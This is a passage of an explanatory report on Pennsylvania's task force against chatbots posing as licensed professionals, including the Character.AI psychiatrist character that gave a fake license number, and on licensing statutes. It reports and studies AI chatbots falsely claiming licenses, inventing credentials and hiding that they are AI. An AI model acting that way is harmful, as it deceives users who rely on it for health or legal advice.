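# Pennsylvania's Task Force on Chatbots That Claim to Be Licensed Professionals

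## Professional licenses and the chatbots that claim to hold them

Pennsylvania's AI Enforcement Task Force consists of 12 state employees who look for AI chatbots that tell users they are licensed professionals, such as doctors or therapists. The Pennsylvania Department of State, which oversees most professional licensing in the state, created the task force in February 2026. On May 1, the Department filed its first lawsuit over such a chatbot, against the company behind Character.AI, a website and app where people chat with invented characters. One character, a psychiatrist named Emilie, had given a state investigator an invalid Pennsylvania license number.

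### The licensing system

A professional license is a state's permission to do work that is illegal without one. According to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *A Comparison of State Occupational Licensure Requirements and Processes*, the requirements can include a minimum amount of schooling, training or experience, passing exam scores, and fees for the first license and renewals.

States require licenses because a client usually cannot judge the work beforehand, and some mistakes cannot be undone. Few patients could tell a trained surgeon from a confident impostor by talking to one. Department officials made the same case to state legislators in April 2025. Their slides, in the Pennsylvania House Professional Licensure Committee's *Informational Meeting Agenda* (2025), describe licensing as protection against "incompetent, fraudulent and unethical practitioners". A group that wants Pennsylvania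 to license its occupation must show, among other things, that the public's health, safety or welfare depends on licensing and that no reasonably less restrictive rule would be enough.

The Pennsylvania Department of State, which is unrelated to the federal department of the same name, runs the state's election systems and professional licensing. Al Schmidt, the Secretary of the Commonwealth, heads the department. Its Bureau of Professional and Occupational Affairs, which dates from 1963, does the daily licensing work of processing applications, checking applicants' education, arranging exams and supplying lawyers. License fees pay for the Bureau and its more than 350 employees.

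Each profession has a licensing board, which writes its detailed rules and can discipline people who break them. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *History of the Bureau*, there are 29 boards and commissions, each with its own statute and between seven and seventeen members. Some members come from the profession and others represent the public. The governor, currently Josh Shapiro, appoints them, and the state Senate confirms them. In April 2025 the nursing board had 340,854 active licensees and the medical board had 112,970, while the Navigation Commission, which deals with the Delaware River, had 36. The counts for all the boards in the officials' slides add up to about 1.05 million licenses.

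Investigators work for a separate unit, the Bureau of Enforcement and Investigation, which has offices in Harrisburg, Philadelphia, Pittsburgh and Scranton. A case can start with a complaint from a patient, a competitor or the police, or with a news story. If a complaint needs investigation, an investigator interviews witnesses, collects documents and gives the findings to a prosecuting attorney, who decides what legal action, if any, to take. Investigators complete about 7,700 assignments in an average year, and they can investigate people without licenses as well as license holders who misbehave. State law keeps complaints and investigations confidential and makes only the agency's final actions public, so outsiders may learn little about an investigation into a chatbot while it is under way.

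Attorney General Dave Sunday heads a separate office that enforces Pennsylvania's consumer protection law against deceptive business practices. The office also keeps its own register of home improvement contractors, according to MyChesCo's *PA Restores Contractor Portal After Cyberattack Disruption* (2026).

### Unlicensed practice and holding out

Unlicensed practice means doing, or offering to do, work that legally requires a license without having one. A man who never went to medical school but examines his neighbors and sells them antibiotics is practicing medicine without a license, even if he tells them he is not a doctor.

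Holding out means presenting oneself to the public as a licensed professional. A woman with no medical training who puts up a brass plate reading "M.D." beside her front door is holding herself out as a physician, even if she has yet to see a patient. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, which reserves medicine to license holders, forbids this.

People often treat unlicensed practice and holding out as the same thing. *Shapiro Targets AI Bots in New Safety Push*, from the local news site MyChesCo, explains "unlicensed professional practice" as presenting oneself as a licensed professional without the credentials, which is only holding out. The distinction is useful for chatbots. A general-purpose chatbot may discuss a user's symptoms at length without ever mentioning a license, and if that breaks the law, the violation is unlicensed practice. A character that claims to hold a Pennsylvania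 medical license raises the issue of holding out, regardless of the quality of its advice. Holding out is also much easier to prove, because an investigator can look up a license number in a minute, while lawyers can argue about when a conversation becomes medical treatment.

### How a character works

Character.AI is the best known of the companion sites, which offer chatbots for ongoing personal conversation or role-play. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has over 20 million active users and 18 million characters. Users wrote most of these characters, and writing one takes no programming. The creator fills in a form with two required fields, a name and a greeting, and may add a tagline, a description and a longer "definition". The site passes this text to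 a language model, and by default anyone can find the character and talk to it. According to Character.AI's guide for creators, *character book*, making a character in the simplest mode takes less than a minute.

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of human writing. To turn the model into a chatbot, a company has it add a reply each time the user types a message. For each reply, the model continues a text that contains the whole conversation so far, with a description of the character the chatbot plays at the top.

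Another companion site, JanitorAI, explains this to its users. Users who create characters write the character's traits and backstory into a "Personality" box, and JanitorAI's *The Basics* advises keeping the text that stays in the model's context throughout the chat under 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The same form has a "Character Bio", which visitors see but the chatbot does not use. A notice there that the character is fictional would therefore inform visitors without changing the chatbot's replies. One of the guide's sample names is "Dan Smith | Retired Lawyer".

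A very short prompt can give a language model a role. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a single instruction to answer as a British nobleman, but notes that a role set this way is hard to keep stable. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare the result to improvised theater because the model starts with a few lines of description and makes up the rest as the conversation requires, unlike an actor who has studied a scripted part.

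Shanahan and his co-authors illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A player asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If it generates that last reply again, it sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start. The co-authors had in mind models without the later training that companies use to make chatbots polite and safe, and they say it is unclear how much that training changes this behavior. Later experiments suggest that chatbots with that training still invent biographies in this way.

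### Where the license number comes from

The psychiatrist character in Pennsylvania's lawsuit had a seven-word public description on Character.AI: "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Its creator may have written more in the other fields, but this description would have been enough for the model to play a psychiatrist.

When a user asks a character presented as a psychiatrist where she trained, the model has to continue a text in which a patient has asked a psychiatrist that question. In the novels, interviews and biographies it learned from, doctors answer by naming a medical school, so a medical school's name becomes a likely continuation and the model outputs one. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the character named Imperial College London. That answer becomes part of the text, and later claims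 have to fit it, as seven years in practice and registration with Britain's medical regulator do.

Next the user asks whether she has a license in Pennsylvania. A doctor treating a Pennsylvania patient would be expected to have one, so "yes" is a natural continuation, followed by a license number. The model's training data included enough license numbers for it to reproduce their general format, a couple of letters and a string of digits. The software never consults the state's register. The character gave the number PS306189, which the petition says is not a valid license number for practicing medicine in Pennsylvania.

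The digits of a license number are the hardest part for a model to get right, even when a correct number exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can learn grammar and spelling from examples because they follow patterns, but nothing about a person's name points to a particular birthday.

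The paper derives a mathematical bound for this by treating the writing of true statements as a sorting problem. A model that can write valid statements can also be used to sort valid statements from false ones, and it writes falsehoods at least roughly twice as often as it sorts wrongly. Where facts follow no pattern, the model cannot sort them, so it will write falsehoods. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. License numbers are as arbitrary as birthdays. For an invented psychiatrist, the only true answer is that she has no license, and the role steers the model away from that answer.

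Later training could in principle teach a model to say when it doesn't know something. Kalai and his co-authors argue that it often does the reverse, because most of the tests companies use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess can raise the score but never lower it, so models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess, often giving a specific answer where a vague one would be more honest.

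The wording of a wrong answer gives the user little warning that it is wrong. In the tests reported in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong (64.0%), but 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong too.

Models given a professional role often don't disclose that they are AI when asked about their expertise. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen models with four questions about the source and limits of their expertise, none of which asked outright whether they were AI. With no role, or with the role of an AI assistant, the models acknowledged being AI in at least 99.8% of answers. With the role of a neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner or classical musician, the figure fell to 36.2%. The rate was lowest for the neurosurgeon role, at 3.8% of conversations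 when models were asked how they had acquired their knowledge. In one conversation, a model invented a medical degree, a six-year residency, several fellowships and thousands of operations, though its role text had described only a renowned surgeon with 25 years' experience at top medical centers.

The models could disclose that they were AI while playing a professional. When Diep added the sentence "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon's instructions, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to put honesty first raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model it was "roleplaying" a neurosurgeon lowered it to 12.4%. The added sentence did not work on every model, but whoever writes the instructions evidently has considerable influence over whether a chatbot playing a doctor discloses that it is software. Diep did not test Character.AI's own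 model, and none of the four questions asked for a license number.

In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other groups wrote to the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of all 50 states, and to the Federal Trade Commission, about therapist characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. They reported that characters had given users fake license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Pennsylvania officials were therefore told of this behavior about eight months before the state set up its task force.

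### How to check a license

Anyone can look up a Pennsylvania license in the state's public register, the Pennsylvania Licensing System (PALS), instead of guessing from a conversation with a chatbot. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *About Professional and Occupational Licensing*, PALS shows a person's license number, whether the license is current, and any discipline by the board. Physicians Thrive, a company that serves doctors, notes that users can search by name, number or location. Updates can take 48 hours to appear. The Bureau planned to move its boards to a new licensing platform, Evoke, during 2026, so the search page may have changed.

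It helps to compare the name and profession on the record as well as the number, because the state has about a million licenses and a made-up number could match a real person's. The search is hardly necessary for a chatbot that claims to be a doctor, nurse or therapist, because the Pennsylvania Department of State tells residents in *Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot* that no AI chatbot is licensed to practice any health care profession in Pennsylvania.

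## How the task force was set up and how it works

### From the budget address to the first lawsuit

Governor Josh Shapiro raised the problem on February 3, 2026, in his annual budget address to the state legislature. According to *Governor Shapiro's 2026-27 Budget Address as Prepared for Delivery*, he said that some companion chatbots pose as real doctors, and that "we've even discovered bots that say they're licensed to practice medicine in Pennsylvania". He called this dangerous and said he would argue that it is also illegal. He had directed the departments of State and Health, the State Police and his Office of General Counsel to look for legal ways to hold the apps' developers accountable.

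State employees had apparently found chatbots that claimed to be licensed before the public had a form for reporting them. Shapiro did not name the bots or say who had found them.

Shapiro also called the field "entirely unregulated", which seems to conflict with the claim that the bots were breaking the law. Pennsylvania had no statute on companion chatbots, and he asked for four new rules in the same speech. His administration holds that the much older licensing statutes already cover a chatbot that poses as a doctor. The task force depends on that view because no new statute supports it.

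Later in February, the Department of State opened an online complaint form, a hotline and an email address for reports about chatbots. The Altoona Mirror's *State targets AI misinformation* places the website's launch after the budget address but gives no exact date. The Department has not given an exact date for the task force's creation either, but by the end of the month its head, Al Schmidt, was describing the task force as "recently" established.

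Shapiro announced the task force and its complaint process on Friday, February 27, at a Boys & Girls Club in Carnegie, outside Pittsburgh, according to PAcast's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI* (2026), a page from the state's media service. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Takes Action to Protect Pennsylvanians Using AI* lists them as part of a larger package that also included an "AI Literacy Toolkit" of guidance for families and schools and closer work with Attorney General Dave Sunday. The administration and Sunday's office agreed to share information about complaints and refer cases to each other.

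Attorney General Sunday issued his own statement the same day, the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Embraces Collaboration in Combatting Harmful Tech, A.I* (2026). He promised to share information and resources and to keep "referral channels open". The statement does not mention the task force or suggest that his staff sit on it.

Shapiro and Sunday appeared together at a community center in West Chester, near Philadelphia. PAcast's *Governor Shapiro Holds Roundtable Discussion with Attorney General Sunday* (2026) gives the date as March 19. Parents there described how five ninth-grade girls at Radnor High School had become victims of what the administration calls predatory AI. One mother called it a crime that neither the police nor the school had known how to handle. The case did not involve professional licenses, and the task force could not have helped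 her. The administration's AI safety campaign is much wider than the work it gave to the task force's 12 employees, but its press releases tend not to distinguish between the two.

The Department sued the maker of Character.AI on May 1, about three months after the budget address, and the administration announced the suit on May 5. *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, calls the suit the first enforcement action from the Department's investigation of companion chatbots.

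### Who is on it, and what they look for

The task force has 12 members, all Department employees. Schmidt told reporters in Carnegie that the Department's enforcement and prosecution units had assembled it, according to *Gov. Shapiro urges Pennsylvanians to report AI chatbots*, a report from WESA, Pittsburgh's public radio station. Those units already handle complaints about doctors, nurses and barbers. Officials have not announced any new hiring, a separate budget or outside technical experts, so the task force appears to be an assignment for existing staff. It is unclear whether any of the 12 work on chatbots full time.

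In February the Governor's Office directed the task force to evaluate whether companion chatbots are "engaging in unlicensed practice under existing law" and to determine what enforcement should follow. The wording was the same in March.

Schmidt described the offense more narrowly in Carnegie, saying that a chatbot breaks the law when it poses as a licensed health professional and also treats a Pennsylvanian. The Medical Practice Act does not require both. It separately forbids practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, and claiming to be authorized to practice it. A chatbot character that gives a false license number but no advice could therefore still fall within the task force's remit, if the Act applies to chatbot characters.

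When the administration announced the lawsuit in May, it said the task force would also evaluate "whether licensees are inappropriately using AI companion technologies", which was not in its earlier description of the mandate. This part concerns real professionals. As a hypothetical example, it might cover a counselor who set up a companion chatbot under her own name and let it answer clients at night. The Department has not defined "inappropriately" or announced a case of this kind.

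The addition, mentioned in a press release about a lawsuit, gives the task force a much simpler kind of case. A licensing board can discipline a counselor directly because it can suspend her license. Character.AI's maker has no Pennsylvania license, so to stop the company, the Department has to persuade a court that a law written for human impostors applies to it.

Both versions of the mandate refer to companion technologies, but the public complaint form refers to chatbots in general. The form's introductory page does not exclude reports about general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and the Department has not explained what it would do with them.

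### What happens to a complaint

The Department has not published a procedure for chatbot complaints, but its complaint page, the officials' remarks and the papers in the first lawsuit show most of the steps a complaint goes through.

People can file a complaint through the online form, which has some mandatory fields. They can also email, or call 1-800-822-2113 from within Pennsylvania or 717-783-4849 from elsewhere. The Pennsylvania Department of State invites reports from anyone who has had a bad experience with a chatbot providing unlicensed health care, and from anyone who thinks this may be happening to someone else, such as their child.

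The Department promises that "trained experts" will review every complaint, and the Governor's Office assigns this review to the task force. There are no published criteria for deciding which complaints to investigate, and no deadline for the decision. Someone who files a complaint can't know whether a screenshot is enough, or whether the chatbot must have claimed a Pennsylvania license in particular.

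If the reviewers want more, an investigator can test the chatbot. The only example on the public record is the Character.AI case. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's petition, a Professional Conduct Investigator from the Bureau of Enforcement and Investigation opened a free account with his state email address while he was in Harrisburg. He searched the site for "psychiatry" and started talking to one of the characters that came up. Anyone can gather this kind of evidence by asking a chatbot the right questions, whereas an investigator looking into a fake dentist may need to find patients who will testify.

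The findings then go to the Department's lawyers. Its chief counsel and two prosecuting attorneys, Todd Kriner and Patrick Greene, signed the petition. The Pennsylvania State Board of Medicine's *Final Minutes* (2026) lists Kriner and Greene among the lawyers who handle ordinary cases against physicians. The petition does not mention the task force, and nobody has confirmed that the two prosecutors or the investigator belong to it.

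At this point the lawyers can go to court. The Medical Practice Act allows the medical board, or the commissioner who runs the licensing bureau, to ask a judge for an injunction without having to show that anyone was injured. An investigator's own conversation with a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist can therefore support the whole case, and the Department does not need to find a user who took its bad advice.

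Schmidt said in Carnegie that companies in violation could also face fines or a ban on operating in the state. The first petition asks the court to order the company to stop the unlawful practice of medicine, but does not request a fine or a ban. The lawyers can also refer a matter to the Attorney General, or presumably close it, as they do with complaints about people. The two offices have not announced how many chatbot complaints, if any, they have passed to each other.

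The Character.AI case seems to have gone through the Department's normal filing system. The electronic file of the petition is numbered 2649004071. The medical board's minutes list its 2026 cases in the form 26-49-004485, so this one was probably 26-49-004071. The number also allows a rough estimate of when the case began. Medical board cases from 2025 have numbers as high as 18,715, far too many for one board, which suggests that all the boards share one sequence of around 20,000 numbers a year. At that pace, number 4,071 would have come up in the first half of March. That would mean the Department opened the case shortly after the Carnegie announcement and took about two months to file suit.

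### Complaints from the public and the Department's own tests

The administration has described the task force mainly as responding to complaints from the public, but its one lawsuit looks more like the result of an employee looking for violations.

After the suit became public, Shapiro told CNN that "we challenged our Department of State" to "go and use this technology and see what kind of risks it posed", according to remarks reprinted in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *ICYMI*. He said investigators reached the psychiatrist character within a few minutes, and stressed that they had used official email addresses and were "not masking who they were". The petition fits this account, since the investigator searched for a whole specialty and picked one character from many results, which someone following up a complaint about that character would not have needed to do.

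The Department's spokesperson gave a different account, or at least a different part of the same one. For *A state task force is hunting for misleading AI chatbots*, a May 2026 report for the nonprofit newsroom Spotlight PA, White asked what had led regulators to Character.AI. The spokesperson replied that the source of the complaint was "confidential", which implies that there had been a complaint.

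The two accounts are compatible. Someone may have complained about the site in general, and an investigator may then have tested it himself. An employee may instead have filed the complaint internally, after a test, to open a case. The petition mentions no complaint, so it does not show which happened.

The complaint counts suggest that the Department will have to do much of the searching itself. By the West Chester event on March 19, Pennsylvanians had sent in nearly a dozen complaints, and the task force was reviewing about 10 cases, according to the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Holds Roundtable Discussion with Attorney General Sunday*. By mid-May the Department had received 18 complaints, White reported. About seven more had arrived in roughly seven weeks, a slower rate than at the start. In its May announcement, the administration gave no count of complaints or cases,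 saying only that the task force "has begun tracking matters". The Department does not appear to have released a later total.

The 18 chatbot complaints are few by the Department's standards. Its prosecutors told the dental board in March that the 29 boards had more than 22,000 cases in 2025, or about 60 a day, according to the Pennsylvania Dental Association's *State Board of Dentistry Meeting Summary* (2026). The prosecution division has 40 attorneys. Dentistry had 692 open cases. On these figures, the chatbot complaints would hardly justify a task force of 12.

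Complaints are probably a poor measure of how often chatbots claim licenses. A fake dentist's patient usually finds out eventually, when a tooth goes bad or the office closes. But a person who believes a chatbot's claim has no reason to report it, and a person who treats the conversation as a game has no grievance. The people most likely to complain are onlookers, such as parents, and those who already know that the state wants reports. The low number of complaints could therefore mean that the problem is rare, or that it is common but few users recognize it. An investigator can learn more about this by searching for "psychiatry" on a chatbot platform for ten minutes than from months of submissions to the complaint form.

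### What the Department has not disclosed

The Department has not named the 12 members or explained how it chose them. White asked about both and got no answer. The Department also has not explained how it decides which sites to test or identified the source of the Character.AI complaint.

It gave White a reason only for withholding the source, and that reason was one word, "confidential". The state's confidentiality rule for complaints supports withholding the source, and the rule is well justified. Someone who reports a chatbot for posing as a therapist may have to hand over the conversation, including anything they confessed in it. Companies also have an interest in confidentiality, because the 18 complaints are only accusations and do not establish violations.

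Officials have also cited the lawsuit as a reason not to discuss the topic. When the medical board met on May 19, one of its members, the physician Mark Woodland, mentioned the task force while summarizing recent news. According to the board's minutes, Acting Commissioner Arion Claggett had recommended holding off on any discussion of the topic because of the pending suit. The board, in whose name the Department had sued, did not discuss the case in public, though its members may well have heard more in a closed session with their lawyer that morning. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that in June a Department spokesperson declined to comment on potential investigations or litigation and encouraged people to report chatbots to the hotline.

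Regulators are normally cautious about pending cases and rarely announce whom they will investigate next, since a warning could give a company time to delete evidence. That danger is smaller here than in most investigations because an investigator can save a chatbot's answers in a minute. Also, a company that hurried to stop its characters from claiming licenses would be doing what the state wants.

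Withholding the members' names is harder to justify, because confidentiality protects complaints and investigations, not staff lists. The investigator and lawyers in the Character.AI case put their names on a public court document, and the medical board's meeting minutes name its prosecutors. One possible reason for withholding the names is that companies might block known members' accounts. The Department has not given this reason, and doing so would be awkward after the governor praised investigators on television for using their official addresses.

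How the Department chooses which sites to test matters more than who is on the task force. Character.AI alone has millions of characters, so the 12 members can test only a tiny fraction. They might start with the most popular sites, those that attract children, or those in the news. Each choice would be defensible, but without knowing which one the Department made, neither the public nor companies that want to comply can tell whether a site that hasn't been sued has passed a test or was never tested.

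The Department could answer much of this without exposing a complainant or an open case. It could publish its criteria for selecting sites and regular totals of complaints received, chatbots tested, cases closed and cases referred. It released totals in March and May, so it evidently does not consider such totals secret.

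## Which professions the task force can reach

Officials have described the task force's targets both broadly and narrowly, sometimes in the same document. The summary of the Governor's Office's February announcement refers to bots that pose as "licensed medical providers", but the body invites complaints about "unlicensed professional practice", which would include a chatbot posing as an architect. Shapiro promised in the announcement not to let anyone "impersonate licensed professionals", while Schmidt mentioned only platforms that impersonate "health care professionals".

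The wording stayed mixed through the spring. In March, the Shapiro Administration repeated the phrase "unlicensed professional practice". In May, the Governor's Office said it wanted a court order to stop bots from "posing as licensed professionals and providing medical advice", which refers both to licensed professionals in general and to medical advice in particular.

The Department of State's complaint page has the narrowest scope. Its title, "Report Unlicensed Practice by a Chatbot", and its reminder that "specific professions" require a license are general, but everything else on the page concerns health care, including the request for reports about chatbots "providing unlicensed health care". In March the Altoona Mirror likewise described the form as a way to report chatbots that give inappropriate medical guidance.

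The broad wording better describes what the task force may do. Its assignment is to look for unlicensed practice under existing law, and the Department oversees unlicensed practice in every profession it licenses. But the task force's known work so far has been about medicine. Its first lawsuit concerns a psychiatrist character, and the tests of other companion sites that White reported in June also covered only characters posing as doctors.

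It makes sense to start with health care because people talk to companion chatbots about their moods and symptoms far more than about structural engineering, and bad advice about medication can injure someone before anybody checks it. But the complaint page may make the problem look more medical than it is. Someone who encounters a chatbot posing as an accountant on a companion site, and then reads the page, could reasonably conclude that the state does not want to hear about it.

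### Professions licensed through the Department of State

The Bureau of Professional and Occupational Affairs lists 29 boards and commissions, 15 of which deal with human health and related services. Physicians have two boards, one for those with an M.D. and one for osteopathic physicians, who hold a D.O. Nurses, pharmacists, dentists and psychologists each have their own. One board covers social workers, marriage and family therapists, and professional counselors. The others license chiropractors, optometrists, podiatrists, physical therapists, occupational therapists, speech-language pathologists and audiologists, massage therapists, and nursing home administrators.

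Veterinarians also have a board. The remaining 13 boards are unrelated to health care. They cover accountants, architects, landscape architects, real estate agents, real estate appraisers, auctioneers, barbers, cosmetologists, crane operators, funeral directors, vehicle dealers and navigation on the Delaware River, and engineers, land surveyors and geologists share one board.

Chatbots are unlikely to pose as members of some of these professions because the work is physical, such as cutting hair or lifting steel beams. Other professions consist largely of giving advice, and a chatbot can imitate them as easily as it imitates a psychiatrist. A user might ask an accountant character whether to report some income, or an engineer character whether a wall can be removed.

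The state can also go to court over professions outside health care. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Engineer, Land Surveyor and Geologist Registration Law* has its own section on injunctions against unlawful practice. An engineer character would be a new kind of case for the task force, but like the psychiatrist, it would not require new legislation.

### Professions licensed elsewhere

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court disciplines lawyers through its own board. A case before the Disciplinary Board of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2022) involved a lawyer with an office in New Jersey whose Pennsylvania license was under administrative suspension. The board had jurisdiction over her because Pennsylvania had admitted her to practice in 2001. The board presumably has no jurisdiction over a software company that no court has admitted to practice.

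A separate statute, section 2524 of the state's judicial code (reproduced on FindLaw), forbids people who are not attorneys to practice law in Pennsylvania or present themselves as entitled to do so. It also forbids them to use titles such as "lawyer" or "attorney at law", or the equivalent in any language, to suggest that they practice the law of any jurisdiction. A chatbot character posing as a New York attorney could therefore break the Pennsylvania statute.

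County courts can issue injunctions under this section, and they have done so under earlier law. The Pennsylvania Bar Association's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee* cites *Ginsburg v. Kovrak*, a 1958 decision in which the state Supreme Court upheld an injunction against a man for practicing and advertising law in Pennsylvania, even though he had a federal admission to practice.

Any violation of section 2524 also violates the consumer protection law, which gives Attorney General Sunday a way to act. The Pennsylvania Bar Association, a private body, has a smaller role. According to its *Unauthorized Practice of Law charter*, the association's committee keeps a central registry of complaints and can investigate them or refer them to local committees.

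Public school teachers need a certificate from the state Department of Education. That department also certifies school psychologists, who can do their normal work in schools without a license from the psychology board.

"Financial adviser" is a loose label for several kinds of work. People who charge for investment advice generally register with the state's Department of Banking and Securities, or with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission if their firm is large. People who sell insurance need a license from the state Insurance Department. The Department of Banking and Securities helped develop the administration's AI Literacy Toolkit, which includes warnings about financial scams. But all 12 members of the task force work for the Department of State, so they would have to refer a case involving a fake investment adviser to another agency.

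### Reserved titles and reserved work

Some licensing statutes are title laws, which let anyone do the work but allow only license holders to use the professional title. Others are practice laws, which reserve the work itself, whatever title the person uses. Suppose a retired teacher with no license charges her neighbors to talk through their marriages. A title law covering "marriage counselor" would let her continue under a different title, but a practice law covering marriage counseling would bar her from doing it without a license.

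A title law restricts who can claim a professional title. A false claim is easier to prove than unlicensed practice, but a company can get around the law by blocking its characters from using the title while letting them continue the same conversations. This would not help under a practice law, which restricts the work itself.

#### Psychologists

The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Professional Psychologists Practice Act* (1972) forbids anyone without a license to practice psychology or offer to do so. It also forbids them to present themselves to the public under any title or description of services that contains "psychologist", "psychology" or "psychological". If the act applies to chatbot characters, one with the tagline "child psychologist" would violate it even if it never mentioned a license.

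The definition of practice includes counseling people about problems with work, family, school or personal relationships, and many conversations on companion sites fit that description. But it covers only services that someone offers or provides "for remuneration". Character.AI's basic version is free, so its maker could argue that a psychologist character there does not practice psychology. The Department could reply that the company also sells a monthly subscription, which costs $9.99 according to the petition. The act also exempts "simple acts of persuasion or suggestion", and a defendant would probably argue that this exemption covers a chat with a fictional character. The title rule applies as soon as someone uses the words it restricts, whether or not anyone pays or the conversation counts as counseling.

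The act otherwise suits a case against a company rather well. It defines "person" to include corporations, and it bars businesses from selling psychological services to the public unless licensed individuals perform them.

The psychology board can ask a court for an injunction, and so can the Commissioner of Professional and Occupational Affairs, who runs the licensing bureau. Neither has to show that anyone was injured. However, the injunction clause covers the "unlawful practice of psychology, as defined in this act", and that definition requires payment. A company whose free chatbot had used the title could argue that the clause does not apply.

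The Department would have a decent answer, because a different section gives the board power to "enjoin" violations of the act in general, which would include violations of the title rule, and the legislature asked for a liberal reading of the whole act. Still, the state would have to win this argument before it got to any questions specific to AI.

The state has used the title rule against people whose conduct resembled a chatbot's in some ways. In a case before the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (1999), the licensing bureau had brought charges over a Yellow Pages advertisement that listed the Counseling Center of Pittsburgh under the heading for psychologists. A chatbot character's tagline serves much the same purpose as a directory heading. In a later case before the Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (2014), the state had charged a man without a psychology license who counseled clients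 by phone and Skype, so the lack of a physical office did not prevent the charge. Both cases involved charges against human beings, and they leave open whether a court would accept the same charge against a company for what its software generated.

The Pennsylvania State Board of Psychology says it regulates unlicensed practice. The board's slides (2026) list Todd Kriner as its prosecution liaison. He is one of the two prosecuting attorneys named on the Character.AI petition, so the board would also have an experienced lawyer for a chatbot case.

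#### Counselors and social workers

Pennsylvania's *Social Workers, Marriage and Family Therapists and Professional Counselors Act* (1987) is close to a pure title law. Its statement of intent limits it to "those who hold themselves out" as having one of the licenses it creates. People without the relevant license may not, for example, claim to be licensed clinical social workers or licensed professional counselors, or use words "tending to indicate" that they are.

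The act protects a few titles even without the word "licensed". Only license holders may call themselves family, marriage or couples therapists, with some exceptions, such as people who offer openly faith-based therapy. To use the title "social worker", a person needs either a license or a degree from an accredited social work program.

The act forbids the unlicensed "independent practice" of clinical social work, marriage and family therapy, or professional counseling. This part of the act resembles a practice law, but it doesn't cover someone who does the same work under another name, because the act defines independent practice as requiring an individual who "styles oneself" as a member of the profession. An older page of the State Board of Social Workers, Marriage and Family Therapists and Professional Counselors likewise describes the people the board regulates as those who "call themselves"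 social workers or hold themselves out as licensed in the other professions.

The board or the Commissioner can also seek an injunction under the counselors' act without proof of injury. The injunction clause is in the same section as the ban on holding out, and payment is irrelevant. This makes the act easier to use than the psychologists' act against a free chatbot that falsely claims a license, even though it reserves much less of the work for licensees. However, the act has no definition of "person" that includes corporations, and many of its title rules apply only to an "individual", so a company would have more room to argue that those rules do not apply to it.

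Neither statute reserves the word "therapist" on its own, which is a considerable gap because therapist characters were the main subject of the complaint that the Consumer Federation of America and other groups sent to mental health licensing boards in 2025. The counselors' act probably covers a character that claims to be a "licensed therapist", since those words suggest one of the act's licenses. But a free character that calls itself just a therapist and discusses the user's divorce for an hour may well violate neither statute. Pennsylvania has not banned AI therapy chatbots, though seven other states have, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

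### The same claim in five professions

Suppose a character on a free companion site tells a user in Pittsburgh, "I am licensed in Pennsylvania." Whether this is unlawful depends on the profession in the character's description. The answers below assume that licensing law applies to fictional characters and that the company is responsible for what they claim. A company could dispute both assumptions.

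| Profession | Is the claim unlawful? | Under which law | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrist | Yes | Medical Practice Act | State Board of Medicine or the Commissioner |
| Psychologist | Yes | Professional Psychologists Practice Act | State Board of Psychology or the Commissioner |
| Life coach | Not under a licensing law, but it may be deceptive | Possibly the consumer protection law | Attorney General |
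| Lawyer | Yes | Section 2524 of the judicial code, and through it the consumer protection law | County courts on request, criminal prosecutors or the Attorney General |
| Accountant | Almost certainly | CPA Law | State Board of Accountancy |

A chatbot character that claims to be a psychiatrist is claiming to be a physician, which is the claim in the Character.AI lawsuit. If the character also said it was a D.O., the case would fall under the osteopathic board and its separate statute. A character that calls itself a psychologist has already broken the title rule, and claiming a license mostly makes the violation harder to explain away.

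For both of these, the Commissioner could go to court in place of the board. Under another statute on FindLaw, the governor appoints the Commissioner, so an administration that wanted to pursue several kinds of fake health professionals could do much of it through one official.

Life coaching is the exception because Pennsylvania has no board for life coaches and doesn't license them. A character's claim to be a licensed life coach is therefore certain to be false, but users have no register to check it against. Nor is the claimed license one that any of the Department's boards protects. The Attorney General might treat the claim as a deceptive business practice, particularly if users paid because of it. The psychology board could become involved, more because of the service than the license claim, if the site charged for the coaching and the conversations went beyond "persuasion or suggestion"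 into counseling about work or family problems.

The law is clear when a chatbot claims to be a lawyer, but the task force has no licensing board to act for in that case. Its members could save the conversation and refer it to the Attorney General under the information-sharing arrangement the two offices announced in February.

Whether the task force can reach a chatbot posing as an accountant depends on whether the chatbot claims to be licensed. Pennsylvania's CPA Law protects the title "certified public accountant", but many people keep books or prepare tax returns without a state license. The accountancy board would have little basis for acting against a character that only described itself as good with taxes. If the character claims a Pennsylvania license, which only that board can grant, the Department can check the claim against the same public register that an investigator would use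 for a psychiatrist.

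## The first case: the psychiatrist character on Character.AI

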